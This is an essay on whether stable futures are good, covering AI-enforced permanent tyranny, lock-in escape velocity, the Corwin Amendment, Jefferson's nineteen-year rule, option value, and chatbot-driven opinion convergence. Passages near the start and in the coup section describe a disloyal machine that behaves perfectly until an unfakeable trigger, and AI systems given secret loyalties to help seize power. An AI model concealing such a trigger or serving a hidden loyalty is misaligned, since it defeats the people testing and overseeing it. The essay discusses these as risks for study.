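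Even loyal machines might change as they learned about the world. To prevent this, a regime could regularly reset them to an earlier state, or have copies that had learned less check the decisions of those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the same facts in different orders, and compare their answers. If some argument kept making the machines disloyal, the regime could ban it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

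In a dictatorship that can never fall, a set of values could last because nobody was allowed to examine it. People sometimes take a tradition's survival as a sign that it has some merit, and this can be reasonable when critics have had a chance to attack it. The survival of values under such a dictatorship would be no evidence in their favor.

Tests could miss a disloyal machine that behaves perfectly until it sees a signal its testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising machines whenever something unprecedented happens, or reading their goals directly from their internal workings. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for it could eventually build machines that are transparent enough, but they are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument.

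Finally, the regime needs enough power to stop anyone from interfering. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and ask whether it could keep that dominance. In 2022, it cost around $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain may use, and they expect the price to fall. A rich regime could eventually afford a machine to watch each person all the time. It might need much less surveillance, as long as it could prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space. If its soldiers and workers were all loyal machines, it might not need to censor its subjects, because their opinions would pose no threat.

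Natural disasters would also be less dangerous to machines than to us. Asteroids and volcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust and killing crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that each copy of a person may pursue its own happiness rather than a common goal. A Politburo of Stalins might therefore be unstable, and machines designed to share one goal would be safer for the regime.

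### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long even if it stopped all progress. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, so a regime could last for trillions only if it left the planet, which it couldn't do if it banned new technology too early.

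They think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, setting aside alien civilisations, which could be stronger than we are when we meet them. A meeting is probably billions of years away, according to the models they cite. Usable energy will also run out eventually, and physicists may have missed something about how the universe will behave over a trillion years. These estimates concern only what is possible, and the paper does not claim that anyone is likely to build such a regime.

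If a regime isn't permanent because aliens might overthrow it, then no human society is permanent, including any good one. A defender of stability could use this standard to deny that the dictatorship is permanent, but then the claim that stability makes a future good wouldn't help us compare the futures we can choose between.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A dictator wouldn't need all of this technology when he took power, because he could use each secure period to prepare a longer one. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. His example is a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years, then for another 20, then 40, and so on. A dictatorship could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone has invented the means to rule forever.

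After 37 such steps the regime would have lasted more than a trillion years. Its chance of getting that far depends heavily on what "very probably" means. If each step had a 99% chance of success, the regime would have about a 69% chance of completing all 37. At 90% per step, the chance would be only 2%. So a dictator who is good at holding on to power won't necessarily hold it forever, and small improvements in reliability can greatly increase the chance of lasting that long.

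MacAskill thinks people in power would have strong reasons to take the early steps. Surveillance that protects everyone from homemade biological weapons would also protect the government, and rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would benefit personally from a regime that lasted as long. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out its possible values are, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

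To see how large that is, suppose that the future will be worth either 0 or 100 and that the odds are now even. The variance would fall by a third if the odds moved to roughly 79 to 21 in either direction by the end of the century. A fall in variance isn't an estimate of the chance of tyranny, because good institutions could also cause it. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values in the United States Constitution might have lasting effects.

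### How likely a permanent tyranny is

Few people have estimated the chance of a lasting tyranny. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours estimates about 0.3% over roughly the next century, by multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it and a 5% chance that they succeed. At that rate, the chance over ten centuries would be about 3%, which is nearer to Caplan's figure. But the two estimates describe different events, and all of the inputs are guesses.

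In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan lowers his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents were free to choose, or raise it to 10% if governments regulated the choice extensively. He worries most that exaggerated fears of disaster will persuade countries to unite under a single government, which tyrants could then capture.

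A tyrant could also start by taking over one country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group might seize power even in an established democracy. Coups usually need the help of many soldiers and officials, and have often failed because some of them refused. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader might need only systems that obeyed him personally. The people who built the systems could also give them a secret loyalty, and a group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan and carry out a coup. Needing fewer people's help would make a coup more likely to succeed, but it wouldn't make the resulting regime permanent.

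### Doubts about whether it could last

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to secure stable values or control of the world. Until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Software doesn't age as people do, but its values often change, and it "consistently rots". Hanson thinks a permanent takeover seems even remotely possible in only one of MacAskill's scenarios, in which a single AI rapidly becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. He has long doubted that this will happen. He also expects competition from aliens in about a billion years.

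The bacteria and the software show that immortality alone isn't enough, but Finnveden and colleagues also assume resets, constant checking and a dominant power at the start. Much software rots because the machines and programs around it keep changing, which would be less of a problem for a regime that had stopped all change. Hanson's doubt about how anyone would become dominant is harder to answer, because *AGI and Lock-in* mostly assumes dominance.

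But Hanson doesn't think we are safe from a bad world government. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he expects that we will soon try a stronger one, and that the lack of outside threats would help it survive even if it were harmful. It might promise more than it could deliver, and in *Will World Government Rot?* he suggests global governance could make the whole world system decay. That would be terrible to live through, but it would keep the regime from lasting. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values.

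Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believes lock-in is a real possibility but lists it among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided one. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. It could even remove the desire for improvement, if a society came to believe that little was left to improve.

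The exception is competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and better technology helps the attackers too. Karnofsky gives three reasons why this outside threat might not last. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain a lead over the others equivalent to several centuries. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

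If defence were that easy, rivalry would do little to help people already living under a tyrant. Democracies could flourish around other stars while one regime kept billions of its own people in fear, because nobody could invade to free them. So Caplan is right that having many countries lowers the risk of a *world* tyranny, but one of those countries could still be a permanent tyranny.

The doubts make a permanent tyranny less likely, but none shows that it is impossible. That possibility is enough to answer the defender's claim that a cruel society can't be stable. Cruelty has made regimes unstable mainly because they depended on people who could refuse to help, flee or rebel, and machines might end that dependence.

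### Three ways to be trapped

Toby Ord counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential even if people survived. In *The Precipice*, he divides such unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds, according to who wants them.

In an *undesired* dystopia, almost nobody wants the world as it is, but people can't coordinate to change it. For example, countries might be stuck in an arms race because each is afraid to stop first. In an *enforced* dystopia, such as the dictatorship considered here, a small group wants the world to stay as it is and imposes this on everyone else. In a *desired* dystopia, which the next section discusses, most people want the world they have because they share a moral mistake.

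These kinds differ in what keeps them stable, and so in what might end them. Countries might end the arms race if they could check that their rivals were disarming, but that wouldn't end a dictatorship, because the dictator benefits from things as they are. People need some power that he doesn't control to end his rule.

A regime might also begin as one kind and become another. MacAskill expects that most people in a dictatorship after AGI would support their leader, because the regime would have designed them to. A government that knew its citizens would never rebel could stop spying on them, and might not be totalitarian. If asked, the citizens would sincerely say they were content. Whether their lives would be good depends on whether contentment is enough, but it would be strange to credit the dictator with respecting wishes he had chosen for them.

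### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours calls life under a stable totalitarian regime "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction", but doesn't argue for this at length. If we count an empty world as having zero value, the truth of this claim depends mostly on whether lives under the regime would be worth living on the whole.

Under Stalin and Mao, most people went on working, falling in love and raising children, and presumably most of them wanted to live. That is some evidence that their lives were worth living, but it is not conclusive, because people can also want to keep living a miserable life because they fear death or their children need them.

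A permanent regime might have to kill more slowly than the worst short ones, because otherwise it would run out of people to rule. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. At that rate, and with no births, fewer than one person in a thousand would be left after a century. But this limit doesn't apply to other kinds of cruelty, and a ruler who could create digital people could always make more victims. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a world dictator might torture his enemies for entertainment.

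If the lives would be worth living, the tyranny would be better than an empty world, and a defender might conclude that this stable future is good. But someone choosing for everyone affected would have little reason to aim at it if a freer society were available. Some people would also say that it is bad for one man to own everyone else, even if his subjects enjoy their lives. More importantly, the defender has to claim that *every* sufficiently stable future is good. Accepting the mild regime doesn't support that claim, because the technology that protects a mild tyrant would protect a sadist equally well.

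If life under the tyrant were worse than nothing, the regime's stability could make the future worse than extinction. Suppose a century under the regime is worth −1, a century in a free society is worth +1, and humanity has 10,000 centuries left. If the regime lasts 100 centuries and a free society follows, the total is +9,800, far better than an empty world. If the regime never falls, the total is −10,000. People who say that survival is always better than extinction, because survivors can hope for something better, assume that bad regimes end.

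The comparison also depends on what follows extinction. The doomsday button ruled out any later life, but a real extinction might not. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates imply about a 75% chance that somebody would replace us. A tyranny that spread through space could prevent any such replacement. Suppose life under it were worth +1 per century, and a replacement civilisation would be worth +10 on average. Ignoring the long wait, extinction would then have an expected value of 7.5 per century, and the tyranny would be worse even though its subjects had lives worth living. The figure of 10 is invented, though, and our replacements might build tyrannies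 of their own.

How bad tyranny is compared with extinction also affects which risks are worth taking now. Caplan's worry about world government can be put as a trade-off. Suppose that a global surveillance system would lower the chance of extinction by *e* but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by *t*. Let a free future be worth *F*, a tyranny *D* and extinction 0. The system improves our prospects if

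*eF* > *t*(*F* − *D*)

If tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, *D* is 0, and the system is worth having as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of tyranny. If life under the tyrant is half as good as a free future, the system is worth having even if it raises the risk of tyranny by almost twice as much as it lowers the risk of extinction. But if tyranny is as bad as a free future is good, the system has to remove more than two percentage points of extinction risk for every point of tyranny risk it adds.

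## Well-meant values made permanent too early

People who mean well and have wide support can still be wrong when they make a future permanent. If most of society goes on sharing their mistake, the result is one of Ord's desired dystopias. A defender of stability therefore can't rule out every bad permanent future by requiring good intentions and wide support, though this condition would exclude the dictator in the last section, who cared more about power than about his subjects.

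### The Corwin Amendment

In February 1861, Southern states were leaving the United States over slavery, and Congress was looking for a way to keep the country together. Thomas Corwin, a representative from Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment, which the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020) reproduces. The amendment would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with the "domestic institutions" of any state. Corwin avoided the word slavery but specified that these institutions included holding people to labour under state law.

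The House approved the amendment on 28 February 1861 by 133 votes to 65, one more than the two-thirds it needed. A few days later the Senate passed it by 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds. President James Buchanan signed it, although presidents have no formal role in amending the Constitution. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a rule "express and irrevocable", and sent the amendment to the states.

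The amendment didn't stop the South from leaving. By that summer eleven states had seceded and the Civil War had begun. Only a handful of states ratified the amendment, and sources disagree about which. Bryant (2003), in *Stopping Time*, a legal history of the proposal, counts three northern states. The National Archives lists Ohio and Maryland, and adds that Illinois approved it by convention, though the amendment called for a vote of the legislature. Congress set no deadline, so the proposal is technically still open, and Rhode Island withdrew its ratification only in June 2026. In January 1865, less than five years after the first proposal, Congress proposed the opposite amendment, which abolished slavery. Enough states had ratified it by that December, and it became the Thirteenth Amendment, as the earlier proposal would have if enough states had ratified it first.

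Some of the amendment's supporters wanted to protect slavery, but others, including Lincoln, thought slavery was wrong and hoped to prevent a war. The latter saw the amendment as a compromise, so it is an imperfect example of sincere moral error. Still, they had to judge that keeping about four million people enslaved was tolerable for the sake of peace. The amendment won two-thirds of the votes in each house.

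The amendment might not have been permanent. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site, Corwin meant to make it unamendable. Bryant argues that this would have failed, because a later amendment could have repealed Corwin's and given Congress power over slavery. Others read the text more strictly and think it would have made the real Thirteenth Amendment invalid.

The country had already tried to make a constitution permanent. Its first, the Articles of Confederation, declared the Union "perpetual" and required every state legislature to agree to any change. Proposals for reform kept failing under this rule. As Bryant describes, the Philadelphia convention of 1787 ignored it and let any nine states set up a new constitution among themselves. James Wilson, a delegate from Pennsylvania, compared the situation to a house on fire, which people must put out without worrying too much about ordinary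 rights. The rule lasted less than a decade, partly because it was almost impossible to change legally.

But slavery could easily have survived the normal amendment process even without the Corwin Amendment. Fifteen states still allowed it in 1861, and an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. If all fifteen had refused, abolition would have needed the approval of forty-five free states, which makes sixty states in total, ten more than the country has today. In the end it took a war to abolish slavery, and a war would not work against a regime that loyal machines protect.

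Suppose such machines had existed in 1861 and Congress had told them to enforce the Corwin Amendment forever. The resulting country would be extremely stable, and elected representatives would have chosen it for the sake of peace. But it would not be good, because it would keep millions of people and all their descendants in slavery. Stability is therefore not enough to make a future good, even when a large majority chooses that future with good intentions.

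A defender could answer that the enslaved people had no vote, and require that everyone affected have one. This would be a great improvement, but some of those affected can't vote. A majority might be badly wrong about animals, or about machines that turn out to be conscious. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, lists the legal rights of digital beings among what could become locked in once AGI exists.

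### Jefferson's nineteen years

Seventy years before Corwin, Thomas Jefferson had denied that any generation has the right to do what Corwin proposed. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, he starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but don't own it outright. A man's claim to his land ends when he dies, so he can't pledge the land for longer than his own life. If he could, he might use up its value for generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same must be true of a whole society, since its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

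To work out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagined one whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then used a French mortality table, which implied that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution is valid for longer, because by then most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead.

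Jefferson's main example was public debt. He imagined that earlier kings of France had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the whole income of French land. He argued that the French of 1789 would still not have to hand over their country, because their rights to the soil came from nature and not from those kings.

Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws is less exact than it looks. Someone who comes of age the year after a law passes would live under it for 18 years without having had a say in it. The rule also treats good and bad laws alike, so a ban on slavery would expire just as a law protecting slavery would.

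The letter is stronger where it deals with an obvious objection, that a generation able to repeal the laws it inherits seems as free as if those laws had expired. Jefferson replied that the two would be equivalent only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests get in the way. It therefore matters a great deal whether a law continues or lapses when people do nothing. The fifteen slave states of 1861 illustrate his point, because Americans had the legal power to change their Constitution but couldn't have used it against slavery. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends a similar rule on a smaller scale, with clauses in major treaties that end them unless governments renew them.

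### The argument from moral error

Jefferson's objection concerns authority. Even a generation that was right about everything would, on his view, have no right to decide for the next one. A second objection is that the people doing the deciding may be wrong:

1. Past majorities confidently held moral views that were seriously wrong.
2. We have no special reason to think we are exempt.
3. So some of the moral views we hold confidently are probably seriously wrong too.
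4. Making our values permanent would remove the means of correcting them.
5. So making our values permanent would probably make a serious error permanent.

Step 1 doesn't depend on today's moral standards being right. Many past majorities accepted slavery and most people today condemn it, so if there is a correct answer, at least one confident majority has been wrong. This answers the objection that we are judging the past by our own standards, which the rest of the argument gives us reason to distrust. Someone who thinks there are no correct answers in ethics can reject the step. They may still want today's values to last, but can't say that those values deserve to last because they are true.

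Confidence and intelligence do little to prevent this kind of error. When Jefferson wrote in his letter about the rights of the living that they are "masters too of their own persons", he held many people in slavery.

Step 2 is the easiest to attack. We have real reasons to think we make fewer errors than people did in 1789. We know more, many more of us can read and vote, and we can learn from their mistakes. But people in 1861 could have said much the same about 1789, and most of the improvement since then came from changing rules that earlier majorities had been happy with.

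Being right about most things may not be enough. Suppose a society makes twenty important moral convictions permanent and has a 95% chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all twenty is only about 36%. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a society that is wrong about one excluded group may well be wrong about another. That would make it more likely that the society is right about all twenty, but also more likely that it is wrong about several at once.

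The argument supports acting on our values while keeping some way to change them. It gives us no reason to abandon any particular view, because it doesn't show which of our views are wrong.

### Could anything ever be settled?

Critics can reply that if the possibility of error is a reason against making anything permanent, then it seems nobody could ever settle anything, including the ban on slavery.

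James Madison raised an early version of this worry in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790). He called Jefferson's idea that laws and constitutions should expire a great one but doubted it could work. He argued that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which helps even the best governments. Each expiry date would encourage factions, and if the public failed to act in time there might be no government at all. Most property rights depend on laws, so property would lose value as the date approached. People would have less reason to work hard for distant rewards, and shrewd speculators would gain at everyone else's expense.

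Madison also questioned the principle. The earth may belong to the living in its natural state, but the dead have improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A debt that pays for resisting an invasion benefits people who aren't born yet, and nineteen years might be too short to repay it. He thought people give tacit assent to the laws they inherit if they don't object to them. Without tacit assent, he argued, even majority rule would have no basis, because everyone who came of age would first have to agree to it explicitly.

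These are powerful objections to making every law expire, but much weaker objections to leaving a law in place with some way to repeal it. The Thirteenth Amendment has lasted for more than 160 years, and hardly anyone in the United States would call the question of slavery unsettled. Yet Congress and the states could still repeal the amendment by the procedure they used to adopt it. So a question can be settled in every sense Madison cared about even if the law that settled it can be repealed.

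People may still use an open procedure to make things worse. Suppose we are 99.9% sure that slavery is wrong, and there is a 5% chance that some later majority would bring it back if it could. An unbreakable ban then has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, while an ordinary ban has roughly a 5% chance of being mistakenly repealed. On these figures the unbreakable ban is better. The argument from moral error is therefore strongest against making permanent a whole system of values, or values that thoughtful people still dispute, and weakest against making permanent a few prohibitions that we have very little doubt about. A later section discusses rules that might also be worth making permanent because they protect everyone's power to revise the rest.

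### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a mathematical account of the value of waiting in an article about environmental preservation. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how valuable the land will turn out to be. Someone who preserves it now can still develop it later.

Suppose that damming a valley would be worth 6, and that leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A developer who must make a permanent decision now should build the dam, since 6 is more than the average of 5. Now suppose that a survey next year will reveal the wild valley's value. A developer who waits can build the dam and get 6 if the wild valley proves worthless, or leave it wild and get 10 if it doesn't, for an average of 8. The extra 2 is the *option value*,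 the value of keeping a choice open when one may learn more before making it. Waiting is better if the delay loses less than 2. This result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the developer cares only about averages.

The same reasoning applies to values. Let a future with the right values be worth 100 and one with the wrong values 10. If a society is 60% confident in its values and locks them in now, the expected value is

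0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64

If it waits until it is 90% confident, the expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91

Waiting also risks a catastrophe that destroys everything before the decision. If the chance of this is *r*, waiting is worth (1 − *r*) × 91, which is more than 64 as long as *r* is less than 27/91, or about 30%.

How long a society can reasonably wait therefore depends on the risk of total loss per century. At 1% per century, the cumulative risk would reach the 30% threshold in about 35 centuries, and at 10%, in a little over three. Waiting could also fail if another group locked in the wrong values first. That outcome is worth 10 rather than 0, so if it is the only danger, waiting is better as long as its chance is below one in three.

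The 30% figure depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Confidence now | Confidence later | Worth of wrong values | Lock in now | Wait, if nothing goes wrong | Waiting is better if the risk of total loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 10 | 64 | 91 | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 10 | 82 | 91 | 10% |
| 60% | 70% | 10 | 64 | 73 | 12% |
| 60% | 90% | 80 | 92 | 98 | 6% |
| 60% | 90% | −100 | 20 | 80 | 75% |

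A society that is already fairly sure which values are right, or that expects to learn little by waiting, should accept much less risk in order to wait. There is little reason to wait if the wrong values would be nearly as good as the right ones, but it is worth taking very large risks to avoid a mistake if the wrong values would be as bad as the right ones are good.

These calculations assume that locking in values now is perfectly safe. If the attempt might cause a war, waiting looks better. The calculations also assume that the waiting eventually ends. A society that stays open indefinitely has its own problems, which a later section covers.

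### Will people learn, and will they act on it?

Expecting our confidence to rise from 60% to 90% means expecting to become more confident in some set of values, not necessarily the ones we hold now. If we knew that further thought would make us more confident in our present values, we should be more confident in them already.

Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, and we now give A 60%. After a period of study we will be 90% sure of one of them. For these probabilities to be consistent, the study must have a 62.5% chance of favouring A and a 37.5% chance of favouring B. If it favours A, we choose A, as we would have without the study, and gain nothing. If it favours B, we switch from A, which is now worth 19 on average, to B, which is worth 91, a gain of 72. The expected gain from the study is therefore 37.5% of 72, or 27, which is the difference between 64 and 91.

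Waiting is beneficial only in the cases where we change our minds and act accordingly. If we switched only half the time when the evidence favored it, the benefit would fall by half, and the largest acceptable risk would fall from 30% to about 17%. If we never switched, no risk would be worth taking.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why decision-makers might not learn what is morally right and act on it. A dictator could learn what is right and not care. If moral beliefs strongly motivate people, he might avoid learning the truth so that he keeps wanting what he wants now. Other decision-makers could commit their resources in advance so that no argument can redirect them, or arrange never to hear the argument. People who do learn and care may find that earlier decisions have left them little room to act.

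A more hopeful view starts from how people spend money as they get richer. The paper describes it with a formula for a person's satisfaction,

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is what the person spends on himself and *y* is what he spends on moral goals. Each extra unit of *x* gives him less than the one before, but each extra unit of *y* keeps giving about the same. For example, suppose that the next unit he spends on himself adds 1/*x* to his satisfaction and that each unit for moral goals adds 0.001. He will spend his first 1,000 units on himself and everything after that on moral goals. If he has a million units, that is 99.9% of his wealth, even though he cares about morality very little. Future people may be extraordinarily rich, so perhaps nearly all of their resources will go to what they think is right.

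But some selfish desires don't fade in this way. Somebody might want to own as many galaxies as possible, as a collector wants stamps. Or many people might each want to be the richest person alive, so no amount of wealth would satisfy them all. More seriously, the moral goals could be mistaken. A civilisation would fit the formula even if it spent 99.9% of its wealth on temples to a god who doesn't exist.

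Some philosophers expect people who want to do the right thing, *whatever it turns out to be*, to agree more as they share evidence and arguments. This seems plausible, but it doesn't apply to people who are attached to a particular cause. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, they can share everything they know and still disagree about whom to help.

The chance that people will learn and act therefore depends on who is in charge and what kind of goal they have, and neither is certain to improve while we wait. Waiting is most valuable in a society where many people can hear new arguments and no single group can ignore them.

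### How much does a moderate error cost?

In the table above, the value of waiting falls sharply if the wrong values are worth 80 instead of 10. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether most mistakes about values would ruin the future or only make it somewhat worse.

Nick Bostrom has suggested a rule of thumb called *Maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. This is good advice if futures divide sharply into nearly worthless ones and nearly ideal ones, because then the only thing worth doing is to move probability from the first group to the second. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues against it.

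The paper separates two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. With *b* for doing nothing special and *x* for some action, the gain from the action is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if we survive. In one of the paper's examples, terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would reduce the value of the future by 5% forever. If a good future is worth 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5. Someone who looked only at the risk of catastrophe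 would choose the world government, even though it would leave us worse off by 4.

This example could hardly arise if Dichotomy were true, because no future would be 5% worse than a near-ideal one in a way that mattered. The paper examines three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

One view is that any reasonably good society will eventually become an excellent one. An argument against this is that people might never learn, or might never act on what they learn.

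Another is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and that many futures would come close to it. The paper describes a hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace on an unspoiled Earth, which seems about as good as anyone could ask. Few people would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. But there seems to be no limit on how bad things can get, since ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. If so, futures could fall anywhere along a long scale of badness instead of forming two groups.

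The third reason is that the best possible use of matter and energy might produce thousands of times as much value as almost anything else. Civilisations would then fall into two groups, those that found this use and those whose value was near zero by comparison. In a survey the paper cites, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is some evidence that value has extreme peaks, but a twofold difference is far smaller than a thousandfold one, and the paper remains agnostic.

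Even if there are such peaks, different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. If those with the best values held 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and that share could just as easily be 10% or 70%. We should also be unsure about all of this, and averaging a picture in which futures form two groups with several in which they don't usually leaves plenty of futures in the middle. The paper notes that the two-group picture could still dominate the average if far more would be at stake in it.

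The argument works well against a strict division, but one critic has replied that hardly anyone believed in a division that strict. Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. The critic proposes a weaker division, in which *most* potential lock-ins that would predictably lead us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. On this view, moderate errors are possible but uncommon, and most mistaken lock-ins are existential catastrophes.

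If the weaker division is correct, the first row of the table is about right or favours early lock-in slightly too much, and it is worth running a risk of around 30% to avoid a mistake. If errors usually destroy 20% of the value instead of 90%, the highest risk worth running is about 6%. Nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. The two sides could agree that a world divided equally between a wise civilisation and a foolish one is an exception to the weaker division, but they have no way to count the exceptions.

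Only a serious error would refute the claim that stability makes a future good, and an enforced Corwin Amendment is serious enough. A permanent society that achieved 80% of what was possible would still be very good, and some people would happily settle for 10% if the other 90% consisted of pleasures nobody has yet imagined. But the loss would last as long as the society did.

### The price of holding values still

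Even a society that chose the right values could lose most of the future's potential value through the way it preserved them. One critic of *AGI and Lock-in* objects that the feasibility of lock-in may matter less than what it would destroy, for example if the only workable method would eliminate 99% of the value the future could have had.

The critic gives the example of a civilisation that has made the greatest total pleasure its permanent goal. One of its machines finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument convinces the machines because of a flaw in how they all reason, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The civilisation fails to achieve its goal despite staying committed to it. It could try to prevent this by locking in one design, but then it would be stuck with any defects in that design. It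 could instead ban all philosophical argument, but it might need philosophy to decide how to use its next invention safely.

If preserving the right values loses 99% of the value, the result is worth 1 on the scale of the earlier example. A society that waited could accept almost any risk of disaster and still expect to do better. *AGI and Lock-in* is consistent with all of this, but the objection counts against reading the paper as a plan.

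### Settling without deciding

Values could also become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Opinions could settle gradually, and people might not notice that they had stopped considering alternatives.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots could make well-meant values permanent too early. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on what people write and prefer. The models repeat those opinions to their users, who become more confident in them, and the companies then train new models on what the users write next. Users and models each treat the other as an independent source, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

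The paper's mathematical model has one chatbot and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate some unknown quantity. At every step each person makes a slightly inaccurate measurement and also hears the chatbot's opinion, which the chatbot has put together from everybody's earlier opinions. Let λ₁ be how much weight the chatbot gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group's opinion ends up at the truth if

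(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and if the left side is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on something false.

Each trip from the people to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by a factor of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is above 1, their weight grows exponentially, while the weight of new measurements grows only in proportion to time. Accidental errors in the first few measurements then soon outweigh all later measurements. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 even if λ₁ and λ₂ are both only slightly above 0.1. A larger group doesn't automatically raise the factor, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

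Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four real posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, including one that called population decline good for future generations. The authority was supposed to be an expert but got its views from the group. In all eight runs, across all four topics, opinions ended up close together near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, they started at an average of about 0.5 and were near 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the simulated people were copies of a single model, which may agree with each other much more readily than real people do.

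For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use and extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the whole collection. They arranged the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on how large a branch of the tree is needed to include two concepts picked at random. The measure is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

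Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change on those dates would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches that they could test, although on one of the other measures it turned upwards at one switch. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

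Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They would like experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots. A fall in diversity is also far from proof of lock-in. People might write about fewer subjects because they have found what the chatbot is good for, and a group can come to agree because it has found the truth. Fact-checking, and knowledge that models gain from sources other than people, would work against the loop.

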